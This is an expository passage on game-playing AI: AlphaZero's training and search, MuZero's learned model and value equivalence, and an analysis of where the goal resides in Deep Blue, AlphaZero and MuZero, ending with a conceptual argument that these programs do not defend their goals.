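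3. A separate process draws random batches of 4,096 positions from the most recent million games and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value v towards the result of the game. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's visit shares π. If the search gave two moves 70 and 30 per cent of its visits and the network had given each 50 per cent, the term is 0.69, and it falls to its minimum of 0.61 when p matches π. The last term, scaled by a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing large.

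The policy therefore learns to predict what the search will do, rather than learning directly from wins and losses. This helps because the search usually chooses much better moves than the raw policy, which is why Silver and colleagues call MCTS a "policy improvement operator". The raw policy guesses from the present board in one pass. The search follows that guess several moves ahead, evaluates the positions it leads to, and shifts its visits when a favoured move turns out badly. Training then teaches the network to approximate the search's result, so the next search starts from a better guess and can use the same 800 simulations to look further along better lines.

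A toy game in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) shows why it matters that the search improves play at every depth. A single player can go left, which ends the game with 1 point, or right, which leads to a second choice between −3 and 2 points. A policy that picks at random averages −0.5 after going right, so a player relying on that average would go left. A search first improves the second choice and finds that going right is worth almost 2, then compares that with going left. With about 1,000 simulations, the paper's variant of AlphaZero's search raised the probability of going right from 50 to 98.4 per cent.

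The search isn't guaranteed to improve on the policy in every position. If the value estimates are wrong, the search visits the wrong move more often and the policy learns the mistake. Outside information enters at the end of the game, when the rules determine the score. Samuel's checkers program learned mainly from its own later evaluations, whereas AlphaZero trains every value on the actual result of a game. In practice, AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier work had led people to expect. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones, and by 70 hours its games were balanced and complicated. It learned to play ladders only late in training, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human players learn.

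### The matches of 2018

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports the main results. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, with the same network design and almost the same settings, for 700,000 training steps. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The hardware is a big reason these times were so short, since the chess run used 44 million games, according to the 2017 paper.

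In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish that still used a hand-written evaluation and had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of 57 per cent, or an advantage of about 52 Elo points. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship, and AlphaZero on four TPUs and 44 cores. These conditions were better for Stockfish than those of DeepMind's first match in 2017, which allowed a flat minute for every move and which AlphaZero won with 28 wins and 72 draws. AlphaZero also won by a large margin against a newer development version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

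In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 world champion program. In Go, it won 61 per cent against an AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in chess, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won the match even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so about one ten-thousandth as many positions. These ratios show how selective AlphaZero's search was, but they don't measure computing power, because each of its evaluations was a pass through a large network on specialised chips that Stockfish could not use. The search was in effect what Shannon called a type B strategy, with the policy prior selecting the lines to examine.

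Silver and colleagues concluded that the result calls into question the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. The match could not settle this, because AlphaZero and Stockfish differed in both search and evaluation. Stockfish has since adopted a learned evaluation while keeping alpha-beta, and it has stayed ahead of Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's design. This suggests a good part of AlphaZero's margin came from its better evaluation.

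### What the visit counts optimise

It is natural to describe AlphaZero as a program that searches for the move with the highest value. A result by Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, makes this description more exact and partly corrects it. Let y be any way of dividing visits among the legal moves. Grill and colleagues proved that the search's actual visit shares closely follow the y that maximises

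Σₐ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

where N is now the total number of visits and |A| the number of legal moves. The first part is the average value of the moves, and a pure maximiser would put everything on the move with the highest Q. The second part is a penalty for leaving the prior. KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over moves of P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)). It is zero when y equals P, and it grows without limit as y approaches zero for a move to which the prior gave some probability.

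Up to a small correction, y(a) is (1 + N(a)) / (|A| + N), so the selection rule's bonus equals λP(a)/y(a). Differentiating the penalised objective with respect to y(a) gives Q(a) + λP(a)/y(a), which is the selection score. Each simulation therefore goes to the move whose extra visit would raise the objective fastest. That visit lowers the move's bonus, so the scores move closer together, and at the optimum they are all equal, as Frankston and Howard point out.

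For example, suppose that there are two legal moves. The prior gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1, but the search finds that the second is better, with Q = 0.2 against 0. With Q held fixed and the constants from the published pseudocode, the optimum is:

| Simulations | Share of visits to the better move |
|---|---|
| 25 | 27% |
| 100 | 51% |
| 800 | 80% |
| 3.6 million | 98% |

With 25 simulations the program would play the worse move, even though its own value estimates rank the other one higher. With 800, the number used in training, it would play the better move, but the policy's training target for that move would be 80 per cent, not 100. The last row is the search AlphaZero could complete in a minute at its match speed, and by then the prior has little influence on the choice. λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the program approaches a maximiser of its value estimates only as its search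 gets longer. Positions deep in the tree get far fewer visits than the root, so the prior keeps much more of its influence there.

The proof compares the visit shares with the optimum for the current values of Q, but in a real search those values change as the tree grows. Two sets of experiments suggest that the description still holds. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact optimum in a scaled-down MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that searches inside a learned model. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the change helped greatly with 5 simulations a move but only a little with 50, as expected if the visit shares approximate the optimum more closely with more visits. Frankston and Howard discarded the selection rule. Their search allocates simulations according to the prior, then computes the penalised optimum at each position, from the end of each line back to the root.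 In Connect-4, Othello and Dots-and-Boxes, with small networks, it trained players as good as those from AlphaZero's search in about a third of the time.

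## MuZero: searching inside a learned model

AlphaZero learned how to judge positions, but every step of its search relied on rules that people had given it. For most tasks outside board games, nobody can write down such rules. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which searches much as AlphaZero does, but inside a model learned from experience. Of the programs described so far, it comes closest to an agent that learns both its world model and its evaluation.

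### Three learned functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide MuZero's network into three functions:

- The representation function h turns what the program has observed so far, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a hidden state: s₀ = h(observations).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action. It returns a predicted reward for that action and the next hidden state: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
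- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for every move and a value: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ). It does the job of AlphaZero's network.

The subscript k counts steps ahead from the real position, which is step 0. In chess, shogi and Go, a hidden state is a stack of number grids, each the size of the board. The designers assigned no meaning to these numbers, so none of them has to stand for a piece or a square.

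### One position, searched without the rules

Suppose that MuZero had trained on noughts and crosses and now faced the position discussed earlier, in which X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and O is to move. If the squares run from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right, X has 1 and 9 and O has 5. The search might go as follows:

1. The program computes s₀ = h(board), and f(s₀) gives a prior over all nine squares. The program looks up the legal moves in the real game and removes 1, 5 and 9.
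2. The selection rule, which is AlphaZero's with rewards added, picks a move, say corner 3. The program computes s₁ = g(s₀, 3). It never draws up a board with an O in square 3, and s₁ is all it has to represent that position.
3. f(s₁) returns a value and a prior for X's replies. A well-trained network would give most of the probability to square 7, which blocks O's line.
4. A later simulation follows 3 and then 7, computing s₂ = g(s₁, 7). X now has two open lines, so f(s₂) should return a value close to a certain loss for O. The program carries this back, the average for corner 3 falls, and later visits go to the edges.

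At step 3, no rule stops the search from placing X on square 5, which O already occupies. MuZero removes illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree it relies on the network, which soon learns to give almost no prior probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search also cannot detect the end of a game, so it may continue past it. In training, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore treated a finished game as a state that no move changes.

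In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of impossible position in a search tree for Gomoku, a game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. One branch put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the predicted value did not change. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

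MuZero depends on the rules outside the search. During self-play, the rules of the real game determine which moves are legal, what each move does, when the game ends and what the score is. People also chose how to encode the moves and what information to give the network. They gave it the last eight board positions in Go and shogi, as in AlphaZero, but the last 100 in chess so that it could predict draws correctly. Schrittwieser and colleagues say MuZero plays without knowledge of the rules, which is accurate inside the search tree.

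### Training over unrolled steps

To train the network, the program picks a position from a stored game, together with the next five moves that it actually played. It computes s₀ from the position and feeds the five moves into g one after another, which gives s₁ to s₅. At each of the six hidden states, it compares the network's outputs with what happened in the real game. The loss is

L = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖², with K = 5

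Here uₖ is the real reward at step k, zₖ is the value target, and πₖ is the share of visits each move received in the program's search at that point in the real game. Each ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its target, and the last term keeps the weights θ small, as in AlphaZero.

In board games, zₖ is the final outcome, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term because nothing happens before the end that earns a reward. In Atari video games, which give points along the way, the target is

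zₖ = uₖ₊₁ + γuₖ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₖ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₖ₊₁₀

where ν is the value that the program's own search estimated ten steps later. The discount γ is 0.997, so a point that is ten steps away counts for 97 per cent of its worth and one that is a thousand steps away for about 5 per cent.

No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the real board, or with the hidden state that h would compute from the board later in the game. Suppose that O played 3 in the example, X replied with 7, and X won. Training pushes f(s₂) towards predicting that O loses and towards the visit shares from the real search at that point. If f(s₂) gets these right, the loss is the same whether or not s₂ also records where the stones are. The corrections pass back through every application of g and then through h, so training shapes the hidden states only by how well they support predictions of policy, value and reward.

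### Results on board games and Atari

In board games, MuZero ran 800 simulations per move and trained for a million steps, using 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. The network it used for each position in the search tree had 16 blocks of layers, compared with 20 in AlphaZero's.

A second test gives better evidence about the model itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained Go programs up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times the search they had used in training. Errors in a learned model could build up as longer searches go deeper, but MuZero's play improved as much as that of AlphaZero, which used the real rules. In Go, then, searching with the learned model worked about as well as searching with a perfect one.

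Before MuZero, Atari games had been hard for programs that plan with a learned model, and the best results came from programs without one. MuZero's median score on 57 games was 2,041 per cent, on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human tester is 100 per cent. The previous best program, R2D2, which learned without a model, had a median of 1,921 per cent. MuZero's mean was 4,999 per cent against R2D2's 4,025, and it beat R2D2 in 42 games after about half as many frames of play. A variant that reran its search on old games to get fresh training targets had a median of 731 per cent after 200 million frames, against 431 for the best earlier program with the same amount of play.

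The averages hide large differences between games. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero scored 243,401 points, compared with 6,952 for the human tester. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and hard to reach, it scored 0 and the human tester scored 4,753. It did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris.

After training, search also mattered less in Atari than in Go. The program's scores rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. It played well even when it chose its moves from the raw policy.

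### Value equivalence

A model that predicts rewards and values correctly can leave out much of the world, and *value equivalence* is the formal version of this idea. The definition uses the Bellman operator, which is one step of look-ahead written as a formula. For a policy π and any function v that scores states,

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is an action drawn from π, r(s, A) is its reward, S′ is the state that follows, and E stands for the average over the possible results. A model has its own rewards and transitions, and using those in the formula gives a second operator, T̃_π. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the model value equivalent to the world, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

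T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

The property thus depends on the chosen sets of policies and functions. Adding to either set can rule out more models, and if the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model qualifies.

A year later, the same group loosened the definition in *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021). A model now has to give every policy in Π its true value, ṽ_π = v_π, but need not match the real environment on any other function. Many models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. In a small grid of rooms, one such model let the agent move diagonally, which the real grid does not allow, but still gave every policy its correct value because the differences balanced out.

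Grimm and colleagues proved that MuZero's loss, in a slightly simplified form, puts an upper limit on this kind of error, but only for the policy gathering the data. Planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model gives correct values for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always picks the same action in a given state. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, since it may be the only optimal policy. Grimm and colleagues also stored past policies and trained MuZero's model to value those too, which gave a small improvement across the Atari games.

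In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed that losses like MuZero's, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and value function, and they proposed corrections. A model that predicts a single next state can be enough for accurate values, but they found advantages in learning a calibrated probabilistic model.

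### Two worlds that look different

An agent is in a corridor with an exit at one end and a lamp on the wall. Reaching the exit earns 1 point, and γ is 0.9. In world A the lamp stays lit, and in world B it switches on or off at every step. An agent that always walks towards the exit gets the same value in both worlds: 1 when it is one step away, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three. A model that tracks only the distance to the exit is therefore value equivalent to both worlds for every policy that ignores the lamp. So is a model that gets the distance right and the lamp wrong. Grimm and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which a model may assign any behaviour to features that never affect value, such as the background of an image.

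The difference matters when the task changes. If the exit gives a reward only while the lamp is lit, an agent in world B may have to wait a step, while an agent in world A need not. The distance-only model lacks the information to work this out. Giving the agent a new utility function would therefore not be enough to redirect it, and the model would need more training.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested a similar case in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers describing each state are relevant to the task, and the rest are distractions, such as a colour and a randomly moving object. The researchers added noise to a perfect model in different places, then planned with the resulting models. Two models whose total prediction errors differed by only 1 per cent succeeded 97 and 37 per cent of the time, because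 the noise fell on the distractions in the first and mostly on the relevant numbers in the second. Over 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, against −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals gave a reward and which was fatal, and the ranking of the models reversed. The planner scored positions with exact values that used only the relevant numbers, so errors on the distractions were harmless by design. The experiment illustrates the principle but does not show how often learned models benefit from it.

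Whether MuZero has a "world model" depends on the definition. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that researchers use the term inconsistently. Oh lists MuZero among the world models designed for planning, but also says the main benefit of a world model is that an agent can learn how the world works once and then take on new tasks by changing the goal or reward. MuZero's model supports planning, since it predicts the results of actions several steps ahead and a search can compare them. But it can't generally be expected to support new goals, because training only encouraged it to keep information relevant to one game's score.

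A model can keep more information if it has to predict value for many goals. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, trained a planner on recordings of simulated robots and other bodies, using every later state in a recording as a possible goal. Their model learns only from how well it predicts the value of reaching such a goal, and the part that predicts the next hidden state never receives the goal. When later given new goals, the planner succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time on 17 datasets, compared with 32.9 per cent for the strongest comparable method without planning. The model's errors in predicting the next hidden state were orders of magnitude larger than those of a model trained to predict states, and training it to reduce these errors lowered the planner's success. This is some evidence that a value-based model can serve many goals, but every goal was to reach a particular state, and the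 training had covered goals of that kind.

### How accurate the model is away from familiar play

MuZero trains its model on the moves it has played, but a search is useful because it considers other moves. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well the model predicts the results of such moves. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

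Their measure compares two sums. For a state and a sequence of n actions, the true value is the discounted total of the real rewards, and the predicted value is the same total using the rewards that g returns:

v = Σₖ₌₁ⁿ γᵏ⁻¹ uₖ and v̂ = Σₖ₌₁ⁿ γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ, with error |v − v̂|

If a sequence of five actions earns 3 points before the pole falls, and the model predicts 5, the error is 2 (ignoring the discount). For a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged v − v̂ over the action sequences that the policy would produce, then took the absolute value.

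They first tested each model on the policy that had gathered its data. The error was close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily up to the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) used in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even on the most favourable policy.

Next they took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. A third test used models saved at different stages of training. Each model was most accurate on the agent's policy from the same stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies the agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search will not find a better policy if the model predicts the wrong value for it. The effect was weaker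 in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

Jinke He and colleagues then tested planning with the learned model. They replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model, and compared searches with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, the search gave every move the same starting probability. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far worse than the same search with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning improved on the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than it did with the true model. In Breakout it never beat the raw policy.

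In AlphaZero the prior mainly saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, He and colleagues found, the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, simulated lines that followed the prior had smaller value errors than lines chosen without it. The penalty for departing from the prior, which Grill and colleagues identified in this kind of search, therefore also guards against errors in the model. Hu and Xu deliberately built a similar safeguard into their planner by limiting its search to actions proposed by a policy that has learned to stay close to the recorded data.

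These were small agents on simple tasks, and removing the value network made planning harder than it is for MuZero in normal use. The evidence for the model is better in board games, and none of the three games was a board game.

### Why planning still works, and where it helps

Guei and colleagues examined MuZero's hidden states by training it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong with an extra network, a decoder, that turned each hidden state back into a picture. In the two board games, the pictures were right for the first few steps and blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games they were worse from the start, with a missing ball in Breakout and blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Training penalized the decoder's errors, so it encouraged the hidden states to preserve the picture in a way that ordinary MuZero training does not. The decoder made no consistent difference to how well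 the programs played.

The predicted values also became less accurate further into the future, but the search averages them. In Go, averaging 15 or 30 successive predictions gave a much smaller error than using a single one, probably because some predictions were too high and others too low. In Gomoku and Pong, the errors stopped growing after a while. Guei and colleagues offer this as the reason MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. The explanation holds for errors in both directions, but a model that consistently overrated one line of play would mislead the search however many predictions it averaged.

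Their test of longer searches fits this account. The program's strength in Go and Gomoku kept rising with more simulations. Its performance did not change in Pong, which it had already mastered, and fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of simulations. Together with DeepMind's own Go result, this suggests that the model's quality depends heavily on the game, and that board games suit it best.

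Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested at which stage search helps MuZero. MuZero uses search to compute the targets that its policy learns from, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves after training. The researchers switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated control problems, and trained each version ten times per task. The table gives median scores, scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

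| Use of search | Score |
|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead, for training targets only | 46.7 |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5 |
| Full search for choosing moves in training, one step for targets | 66.7 |
| Full search for both, none after training | 90.3 |
| Full search throughout (MuZero) | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training. After training, it added a little in most tasks and a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Even in training, deep search was often unnecessary, and looking only two steps ahead gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go. This agrees with the suggestion by He and colleagues that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies.

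A better model would not have changed much. When Hamrick and colleagues let the trained programs search with the true simulator instead of the learned model, the median gain was only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

The policy prior mattered far more than the model. When the researchers replaced MuZero's search with one that expands every move in turn without a prior, performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. With the simulator, the failure came from the value network, which was unreliable on moves the policy would rarely make.

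They also tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar conditions, using a simplified Pac-Man game. Programs trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes then played in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and longer searches lowered scores. Searching with the true simulator helped more, especially for programs that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

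## Where the goal sits in each program

MuZero's policy, value function and model are all learned, so no line in its search code specifies the goal. AlphaZero's search code does have such a line, which scores finished games, but it determines only part of how the program plays. People wrote nearly everything that affects Deep Blue's choice of move. The word "objective" has at least four meanings, so any comparison of these programs has to start by distinguishing those meanings.

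### Four meanings of "objective"

- The *outcome* is what the rules assign when a game ends: a win, a draw or a loss, or the points total of a video game.
- The *search score* is the number that the search compares when it chooses between moves.
- The *training signal* is the target towards which learning adjusts the program's weights.
- The *aim in play* is whatever the finished program in fact steers its games towards.

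In a strong program the four mostly agree, but they can differ. Deep Thought 2 at first could not recognise bishops on opposite colours. If it was a pawn ahead with such bishops, its search score showed the usual advantage for an extra pawn, although the likely outcome was a draw.

Designers must also choose how to turn outcomes into numbers, because the rules of chess do not fix how much a draw is worth compared with a win. Silver and colleagues chose +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss in AlphaZero, which affects how it plays. Suppose one move leads to a win 40 per cent of the time, a draw 30 per cent and a loss 30 per cent, and another to a win 20 per cent of the time, a draw 75 per cent and a loss 5 per cent. The moves are worth 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 and 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, so AlphaZero would prefer the second, which wins half as often. If a draw counted as −0.5, the values would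 be −0.05 and −0.225, and it would prefer the first. AlphaZero also does not favour a quick win over a slow one, because a win counts +1 whenever it comes.

In Atari games, the outcome and MuZero's training signal differ by design. The final score counts all points equally, but the training signal discounts later ones. Given a choice between 1 point now and 10 points a thousand steps later, a perfectly trained MuZero would take the 1 point and end with a lower score, because discounting reduces the value of the later 10 points to about 0.5.

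The table sets out the four meanings for each program.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Win, draw or loss | Win, draw or loss | Win, draw or loss; points in Atari |
| Search score | Hand-written evaluation, with exact results for finished games and small endgames | Average of the network's values, with exact results for finished games | Average of the network's predicted rewards and values |
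| Training signal | None for most weights; strong players' moves for king safety | Final outcome (value) and the search's visit shares (policy) | The same, plus real rewards and the program's own later estimates in Atari |
| Aim in play | Positions that score well about 12 ply ahead, or further in forcing lines | Moves with a high estimated outcome, within reach of the policy prior | The same, inside a learned model |

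The search scores of AlphaZero and MuZero look alike but have different sources. AlphaZero's search takes the real result from the rules when a line reaches the end of the game, whereas Schrittwieser and colleagues had MuZero's search always use the network's value. Its rewards are predictions as well. In an Atari game, a simulation that takes two steps and then stops sends back the total

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²v

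where the dynamics function supplies the rewards r₁ and r₂ and the prediction function supplies the value v. If these are 0, 10 and 50, then G = 0 + 9.97 + 49.70 ≈ 59.7. None of these numbers comes from the game itself. Real points enter only after the program has made a move, when training compares them with what the network predicted.

The search rescales every average by the lowest and highest averages found so far in its own tree. If those are 40 and 60, an average of 55 becomes (55 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.75, and it would still be 0.75 in a game where all the numbers were a thousand times larger. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed it this way because specifying what counts as a large score would have meant supplying knowledge about each game.

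### Making a trained program try to lose

One way to test how separable the goal is in each finished program is to ask how much of the program would have to change for it to play chess well if giving checkmate lost the game and both players knew this. A program that searches noughts and crosses to the end needs only the signs of its win and loss scores swapped to play the version in which three in a row loses. Any agent whose goal was a separate plug-in part would also need only that change.

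Some of Deep Blue would still work if the goal were to get checkmated. Alpha-beta pruning works on any scores, and changing the sign of the score for checkmate would be trivial. A computer could rebuild the endgame databases from the reversed results. But the opening book, the grandmaster statistics, and the weights on more than 8,000 evaluation features all record how to win at ordinary chess.

Reversing the sign of every weight would not solve this. Deep Blue would give its pieces away, and it would rate a position highest when its bare king faced a full army. In the reversed game that position should be a draw, because a lone king can never give checkmate and the opponent can easily avoid giving it. Extra pieces may even be an advantage because they can restrict the other side's moves, as in the chess problems called selfmates, where White forces an unwilling Black to give checkmate. Deep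 Blue's team would therefore have to work out again what makes a position good, and they would need a new chip if that called for features the existing one did not compute.

Suppose an engineer tries to reverse AlphaZero's goal by reversing the score of finished games in the rules that the search consults, leaving the network unchanged. For most of a game, few simulated lines reach the end, so nearly every value that the search averages comes from the network, and the program still plays strong ordinary chess. The change affects its play only when the search can reach checkmate. A move that gives mate now scores −1, while the network still values other moves from a winning position at close to +1. So the program would build an overwhelming attack but never give checkmate, shuffling its pieces until a drawing rule ended the game.

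The engineer might then reverse the sign of the network's value too. This has the same defect as reversing Deep Blue's weights, and here the reason is easy to write down. A position's value depends on how the players continue, and AlphaZero's network learned from games in which both sides played to win, so that

v(s) ≈ E[ z | s, both sides play ordinary chess ]

−v(s) ≈ E[ −z | s, both sides play ordinary chess ]

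where z is the ordinary final outcome. The program needs E[ −z | s, both sides play reversed chess ], and changing the sign of v doesn't produce it, because the condition after the bar has to change as well.

A position from noughts and crosses shows the difference. With the squares numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, X holds 5, 6, 7 and 9, O holds 1, 2 and 8, and O is to move. In the ordinary game O plays 3, completes the top row and wins, so a perfect value network gives the position +1 for O. In the misère game O plays 4, and X has to take 3, the only empty square, which completes a line and loses. The position is therefore worth +1 to O in both games, but reversing the network's value gives −1, the largest possible error. Searching two moves ahead would correct the error here, but in the middle of a chess game the search seldom reaches the end.

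The reversed value would do better if only AlphaZero played to lose and its opponent still played to win. AlphaZero would probably lose from a position that the network rates near −1 even while trying to win, so a program trying to lose should look for such positions. The engineer would have to change the search so that it no longer treated the opponent's gain as the program's loss. It is also far easier to lose to an opponent who is trying to win than to one who is trying to lose.

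Even with a correct value function, AlphaZero would have the wrong policy prior. When moves have roughly equal values, the search divides its visits in proportion to the prior, so a move with a prior of one in a thousand gets about one of 800 simulations. Good moves in the reversed game would often be terrible in the ordinary one, and so would have priors about that low. The engineer could give every move an equal prior, but 800 simulations over 30 legal moves is about 27 per move, fewer than one for each reply the opponent might make.

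MuZero would need the most work to turn into a player that tries to lose. Reversing the real scoring of finished games would have no effect on a trained MuZero, because its search never uses that scoring. Reversing its predicted rewards and values would fail for the same reason as in AlphaZero. A player trying to lose would also constantly choose moves that the trained agent was unlikely to choose, and the model is least accurate on those moves.

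In all three programs, the scoring of the outcome is easy to change, but most of the play depends on parts fitted to the old scoring. Giving AlphaZero or MuZero a new goal would mean changing the scoring and training again. The same training procedure had already worked for chess, shogi and Go, which *Learning to Play* finds surprising, but it produced a separate copy of the program for each game, and the chess copy cannot play shogi. The goal can therefore be replaced in AlphaZero's training procedure, but only to a small extent in the trained program.

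### Stored goals and attributed goals

People often credit a program with aims that no part of it contains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example in a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. The designer of a chess program had told Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. But no part of the program stated that aim. The early queen moves resulted from how its parts worked together.

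Dennett meant this as an objection to Fodor's theory, on which wanting or believing something requires an internal representation with that content. Fodor replied that a system can follow rules for handling its representations without representing the rules themselves. His theory requires a rule to be represented only where consulting it is one of the causes of what the system does. The chess program represents the board but never looks up "get the queen out early", so the theory does not predict that anyone will find that sentence inside.

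The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, worked out how a program could come by such a habit without representing it:

- *From the order of its steps.* A program considers its low-value pieces first and moves on to the queen only if no other move is acceptable. Its evaluation rewards aggression, which suits the later stages of the game. Early on, hardly any move is aggressive enough, so the program soon gets to the queen.
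- *From its opponents.* A program has tactics for controlling the centre, but they are poor ones. Good opponents exploit them until only a queen move will protect the program's knights. Cummins remarks that the goal is then really the opponent's.
- *From an instruction.* The code says to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. The program carries this out, but the instruction is not among the things it can reason about, any more than a rubber band represents a rule to stretch when pulled. The programmer is the one who believes in early queen moves.

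If the behaviour comes from an explicit instruction, a programmer can change it by deleting that instruction. In the other two cases, the programmer has to alter the evaluation or the tactics for the centre, neither of which mentions the queen.

AlphaZero's preference for certain openings is a habit of this kind. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had discovered the 12 openings people play most often by itself and played them all frequently in training. An observer could say that it favoured some of them, and this would help predict its games, but the program holds no list of preferred openings. The preferences come from the network's weights and the search.

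AlphaZero's goal of winning falls between the two kinds. Its search chooses moves using numbers that stand for the outcome, namely the network's values and the real results of finished games. In Fodor's terms, those numbers are explicit and help cause the choice. But the preference for higher numbers exists only as an instruction that the program executes, and no data structure in AlphaZero represents winning as good. If the network chooses moves directly from its policy, without search, those numbers play no part in the choice either. "It is trying to win" then describes the policy in the same way that "it thinks it should get its queen out early" described Dennett's chess program.

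### Fixed by construction or defended by the agent

A goal may stay the same because no process in the system can alter it, or because the system acts to prevent changes. These two cases are easy to confuse.

AlphaZero's scoring of finished games is fixed by construction, and neither search nor training changes it. Everything that depends on the scoring changes greatly during training, then stops changing when training ends. So far this fits the definition of a wrapper mind, which requires a final goal that nothing inside the agent can change.

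In Atari, MuZero's training signal is less cleanly separated from the program. The value target adds ten steps of real points to the program's own estimate of what follows, so in a long game most of the target can be that estimate. To guard against the dangers of a program training on its own estimates, Samuel fixed one term by hand. In MuZero the real points in each target serve that purpose, and the program cannot change how the game awards them.

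Neither program defends its goal. To do that, a program would need a model in which its goal could change and an action that made that change less likely. AlphaZero's search tree contains only chess positions and legal moves. No position represents an engineer editing the code that scores finished games, so no move can earn a higher value by preventing the edit. The search also chooses the program's later moves by the same rule and values as its present ones, so it cannot represent a future in which the program plays for something else. Cummins makes a related point about software in general: the computer reads a chess program's code in order to run it, but the chess program has no access to that code as information.

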